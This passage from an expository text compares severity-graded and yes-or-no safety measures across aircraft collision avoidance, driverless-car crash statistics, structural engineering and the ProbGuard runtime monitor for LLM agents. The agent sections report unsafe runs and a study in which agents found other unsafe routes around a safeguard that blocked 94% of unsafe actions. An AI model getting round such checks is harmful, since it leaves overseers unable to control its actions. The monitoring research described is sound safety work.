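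These costs determine how many alerts the designers will accept to prevent one near mid-air collision. Suppose a near mid-air collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01 (invented figures). An alert is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near mid-air collision by more than one percentage point, so the designers would accept up to 100 alerts to prevent one. If one near mid-air collision in twenty is an actual collision, they would accept up to 2,000 alerts to prevent one actual collision.

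The designers adjusted the penalties over fifteen months and nine versions, checking after each whether simulated flights looked acceptable, rather than deriving them by asking people to choose between gambles. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS but told pilots to climb or descend more often, which disrupts a flight more than an instruction to level off. In effect, these versions counted all alerts alike. Holland and colleagues then raised the general penalty for an alert and added one that grew with the change in vertical speed the alert demanded. The final version gave 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS.

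The designers of ACAS X didn't grade near mid-air collisions in the same way, and this can affect what the system does in an emergency. Katz and colleagues show that a simplified version gives no advice just before a collision, because neither climbing nor descending can prevent it and an alert would only add a small penalty. In another simplified version, pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond, so the system stays silent for the last five seconds before a collision.

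If advice really can't help, silence does no harm. But suppose that climbing could no longer get the aircraft 100 feet apart, though it could still get them 50 feet apart and stop them from touching. If the only large cost is for a near mid-air collision, the system would stay silent here too, since the event happens either way. An extra cost for an actual collision would make it tell the pilot to climb. (The full version of ACAS X allows for pilots who respond quickly, so it can give useful advice later than the simplified one, but that doesn't change what counts as a success.)

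### Crashes by injury

Police in the United States record the worst injury in each road crash on a five-step scale from no apparent injury to death. Companies that test driverless cars must also report the worst injury in a crash to the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, publishes separate rates for crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag inflated, and crashes with a serious or fatal injury.

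Waymo reported that over 96 million driverless miles up to June 2025, its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 91% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury. Its cars therefore had 20% as many injury crashes and 9% as many serious ones, so their injury crashes were less than half as likely to be serious as those of human drivers (0.09 / 0.20 = 0.45). Anyone who saw only the 80% figure would miss the lower average severity and underestimate the difference.

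A single count can also favour the more dangerous fleet. Here are invented figures for two fleets that drive the same distance:

| Fleet | All crashes | Crashes with any injury | Crashes with a serious or fatal injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Fast | 70 | 20 | 10 |

The fast fleet has fewer crashes because it spends less time on the road, but its crashes are worse. The three columns are nested, like the weighted specifications for the warehouse robot, so a city that had decided how bad each kind of crash is could combine the columns into one score.

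Milder events are more common, so researchers can measure their rates sooner. If one injury crash in twenty is serious, a company needs about twenty times as many miles to estimate its rate of serious crashes as precisely as its rate of injury crashes. Aviation engineers count near mid-air collisions for the same reason. Unlike them, Waymo also publishes its count of the rarer, more important events, even though that count is less certain.

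Injury categories still merge some very different crashes. A crash that breaks a passenger's hip and a crash that kills four people each count once as "serious or fatal". The counts also leave out frightening near misses, which mattered a good deal to people who compared driving videos.

### A probability monitor for AI agents

Researchers have begun to use satisfaction probability to supervise AI agents, programs that choose a series of actions with the help of a language model. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that predicts whether an agent is about to break a rule. It works in four steps:

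1. Reduce each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen.
2. Record the agent at work, and count how often each combination of facts follows each other one. These frequencies give a Markov chain. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so that transition has a probability of about 17%.
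3. While the agent works, use PRISM to calculate the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state from its current one.
4. If that probability is below a threshold, stop the agent or warn it.

For rules with deadlines, the monitor also needs a countdown. One traffic rule requires a car to move off within ten seconds once the light is green and nobody is in the way. The monitor starts the countdown when both conditions are met and cancels it if the car moves. If the countdown runs out, the monitor enters a state called "viol", which it can never leave. A car that sets off a second late puts the monitor in the same state as one that blocks the junction all afternoon. From then on, the probability of keeping the rule is 0 whatever the car does, so the monitor can't show whether the car is putting things right.

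In the household example, a rule forbids the agent from leaving the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The agent has started cooking and plans to go and do something else. The monitor estimates the probability of staying safe at 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so it adds a warning to the agent's instructions. The warning names the rule, describes the current state and gives the evidence for the prediction. The agent can then turn off the stove before it leaves.

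Whether 0.9 is a sensible threshold depends on severity. Let c be the utility lost by interrupting the agent and s the utility lost if it breaks the rule, and suppose that an interruption always prevents the violation. Interrupting is worthwhile when (1 − P) × s is greater than c, where P is the probability of staying safe. In other words, the monitor should step in when

P < 1 − c/s

A threshold of 0.9 is right if breaking the rule is ten times as bad as an interruption, and 0.999 is right if it is a thousand times as bad. Wang and colleagues' algorithm takes both a rule and a threshold as input, so a designer can set each rule's threshold according to how bad its violations are on average.

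But the monitor can't distinguish between violations of the same rule. A pan left unattended may boil dry if it holds water, or burn the house down if it holds hot oil. The stove rule's three facts don't include what is in the pan, so the monitor gives both situations the same probability and applies the same threshold. A designer who thought of this could add the missing fact and write a separate rule for oil.

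The estimates are also rough, because Wang and colleagues learned each model from 30 recordings. By their analysis, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take at least 185 recordings for the driving models and 530 for the household ones. Even then, the true probability could be 0.96 when the estimate is 0.86, which would put it above the threshold.

In a driving simulator, the monitor gave a warning before every violation, but how early depended on the threshold. The times below are averages in seconds:

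| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failing to stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Collision while turning left | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision in another scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Safe scenarios flagged by mistake | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a threshold at which the monitor also flagged every safe scenario, so that warning doesn't help tell unsafe scenarios from safe ones. The 15.84-second warning for the yellow light is more useful because the monitor gave it at a threshold that caused no false alarms.

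The household tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rate of unsafe behaviour without a monitor says little about newer agents. The comparison between ways of responding is more informative:

| Response to a predicted violation | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent (threshold 0.5) | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent (threshold 0.9) | 2.60% | 10.42% |
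| Warn the agent (threshold 0.9) | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.5 did worse on both measures, so choosing between the two doesn't require weighing safety against usefulness.

The other choices depend on how bad an unsafe run is. Compared with no monitor, warning prevents about 27 unsafe runs in every hundred but reduces completed tasks by about 12. It's worthwhile if an unsafe run does at least 0.44 times as much harm as a completed task does good. Stopping the agent at 0.9 prevents another 11 unsafe runs but loses another 37 completed tasks, so it's better only if an unsafe run is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a completed task is good. Someone would stop the agent if they were worried about house fires, but might not if they were worried only about broken plates.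 The figures don't measure how harmful the unsafe runs were.

### Safety checks for other agents

Few safety checks for agents predict the probability of a violation over a whole run. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour. They found that monitoring agents as they work is the most mature way to enforce safety, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches. They list enforcing safety over whole plans among the most important open problems.

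Their definition of a safety property allows LTL, CTL and PCTL formulas. But they check whether a single plan satisfies the formula, so probability plays no role. Their main measure is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without violating the property. An agent that sends one email to the wrong colleague and an agent that deletes a company's customer records both score zero for the task.

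Counting whole tasks can reveal failures that counting actions misses. Dantas and colleagues discuss a study in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. An operator who saw only the 94% would think the safeguard worked well. This is only one study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main findings as very weak.

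### Measuring the extent of a failure

Structural engineers face the same question when they calculate the probability that a beam or a bridge will fail. Rockafellar and Royset (2010), in *On Buffered Failure Probability in Design and Optimization of Structures*, object that this probability ignores how far the load exceeds what the structure can bear. They propose a "buffered" failure probability. To calculate it, engineers start with the worst cases and add the next worst until load minus capacity averages zero across the group. The buffered probability is the total probability of the cases in that group.

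Suppose two beams each have a 99% chance of having 10 tonnes of strength to spare. In the other 1% of cases, the first beam is overloaded by 10 tonnes and the second by 90. Both have a failure probability of 1%. For the first beam, safe cases with a total probability of 1% are enough to balance the overloads, so its buffered failure probability is 1% + 1% = 2%. The second beam needs safe cases with a total probability of 9%, because 9% × 10 = 1% × 90, so its buffered failure probability is 1% + 9% = 10%.

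The measure is closely related to CVaR, the average over the worst cases. It is never lower than the ordinary failure probability, and it's often easier to optimise. It measures severity in tonnes of excess load, so it suits a structure that suffers more damage the more it is overloaded. If both beams collapse completely and kill the same number of people, the extra 80 tonnes do no additional harm, and the ordinary failure probability is the better measure.

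Graded measures can also be awkward when a system has many different limits. Wang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with REDriver, a monitor that warns when a car's robustness value gets too low. Robustness values depend on units, so it's hard to find one threshold that suits both speeds and distances. At its lowest threshold, REDriver gave no advance warning of the yellow-light violation. Probabilities always run from 0 to 1, and a threshold of 0.9 means the same thing for a speed limit as for a rule about a stove.

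### Why engineers keep yes-or-no properties

A yes-or-no property is easier to check than a score. Researchers have used neural networks to compress the large table of costs inside ACAS X, and they need to know that the compressed version still gives sensible advice. Katz and colleagues give the example of proving that when both aircraft are flying level and the other aircraft is below the pilot's, the network always advises the pilot to climb rather than descend. The designers built the system with graded costs, but a person can understand this property and a computer can prove it without knowing any of the costs.

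Yes-or-no properties are also easy to combine. If engineers have a limit on the probability of each failure, the probability that at least one happens is no more than the sum of the limits, even if the failures are related. The FAA's limit of 10⁻⁹ comes from similar reasoning. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures of an airplane's systems to happen no more than about once in ten million flight hours, and they assumed that each airplane had about a hundred ways to suffer one, so they divided 10⁻⁷ by 100. They didn't have to compare a brake failure with a rudder failure, because both were already in the same class.

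Finally, people with different priorities can audit a yes-or-no property together, as the pedestrian and the warehouse operator could. Airlines, pilots' unions, manufacturers and regulators all help set the standards for collision-avoidance systems. They may never agree on how many needless alerts are as bad as one collision, but they can agree from a radar record whether two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A score that included each pilot's fright or each passenger's delay would be closer to what people care about, but much harder to work out from a record.

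An auditor can check several properties against the same record without losing any of these advantages. The hard part is writing the properties correctly, and each additional property adds to that work. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models correctly translated requirements from English into a formal planning language only 25% to 34% of the time. If a team automates this step, someone needs to check that the formula labelled "catastrophic" describes the failures it is meant to cover.
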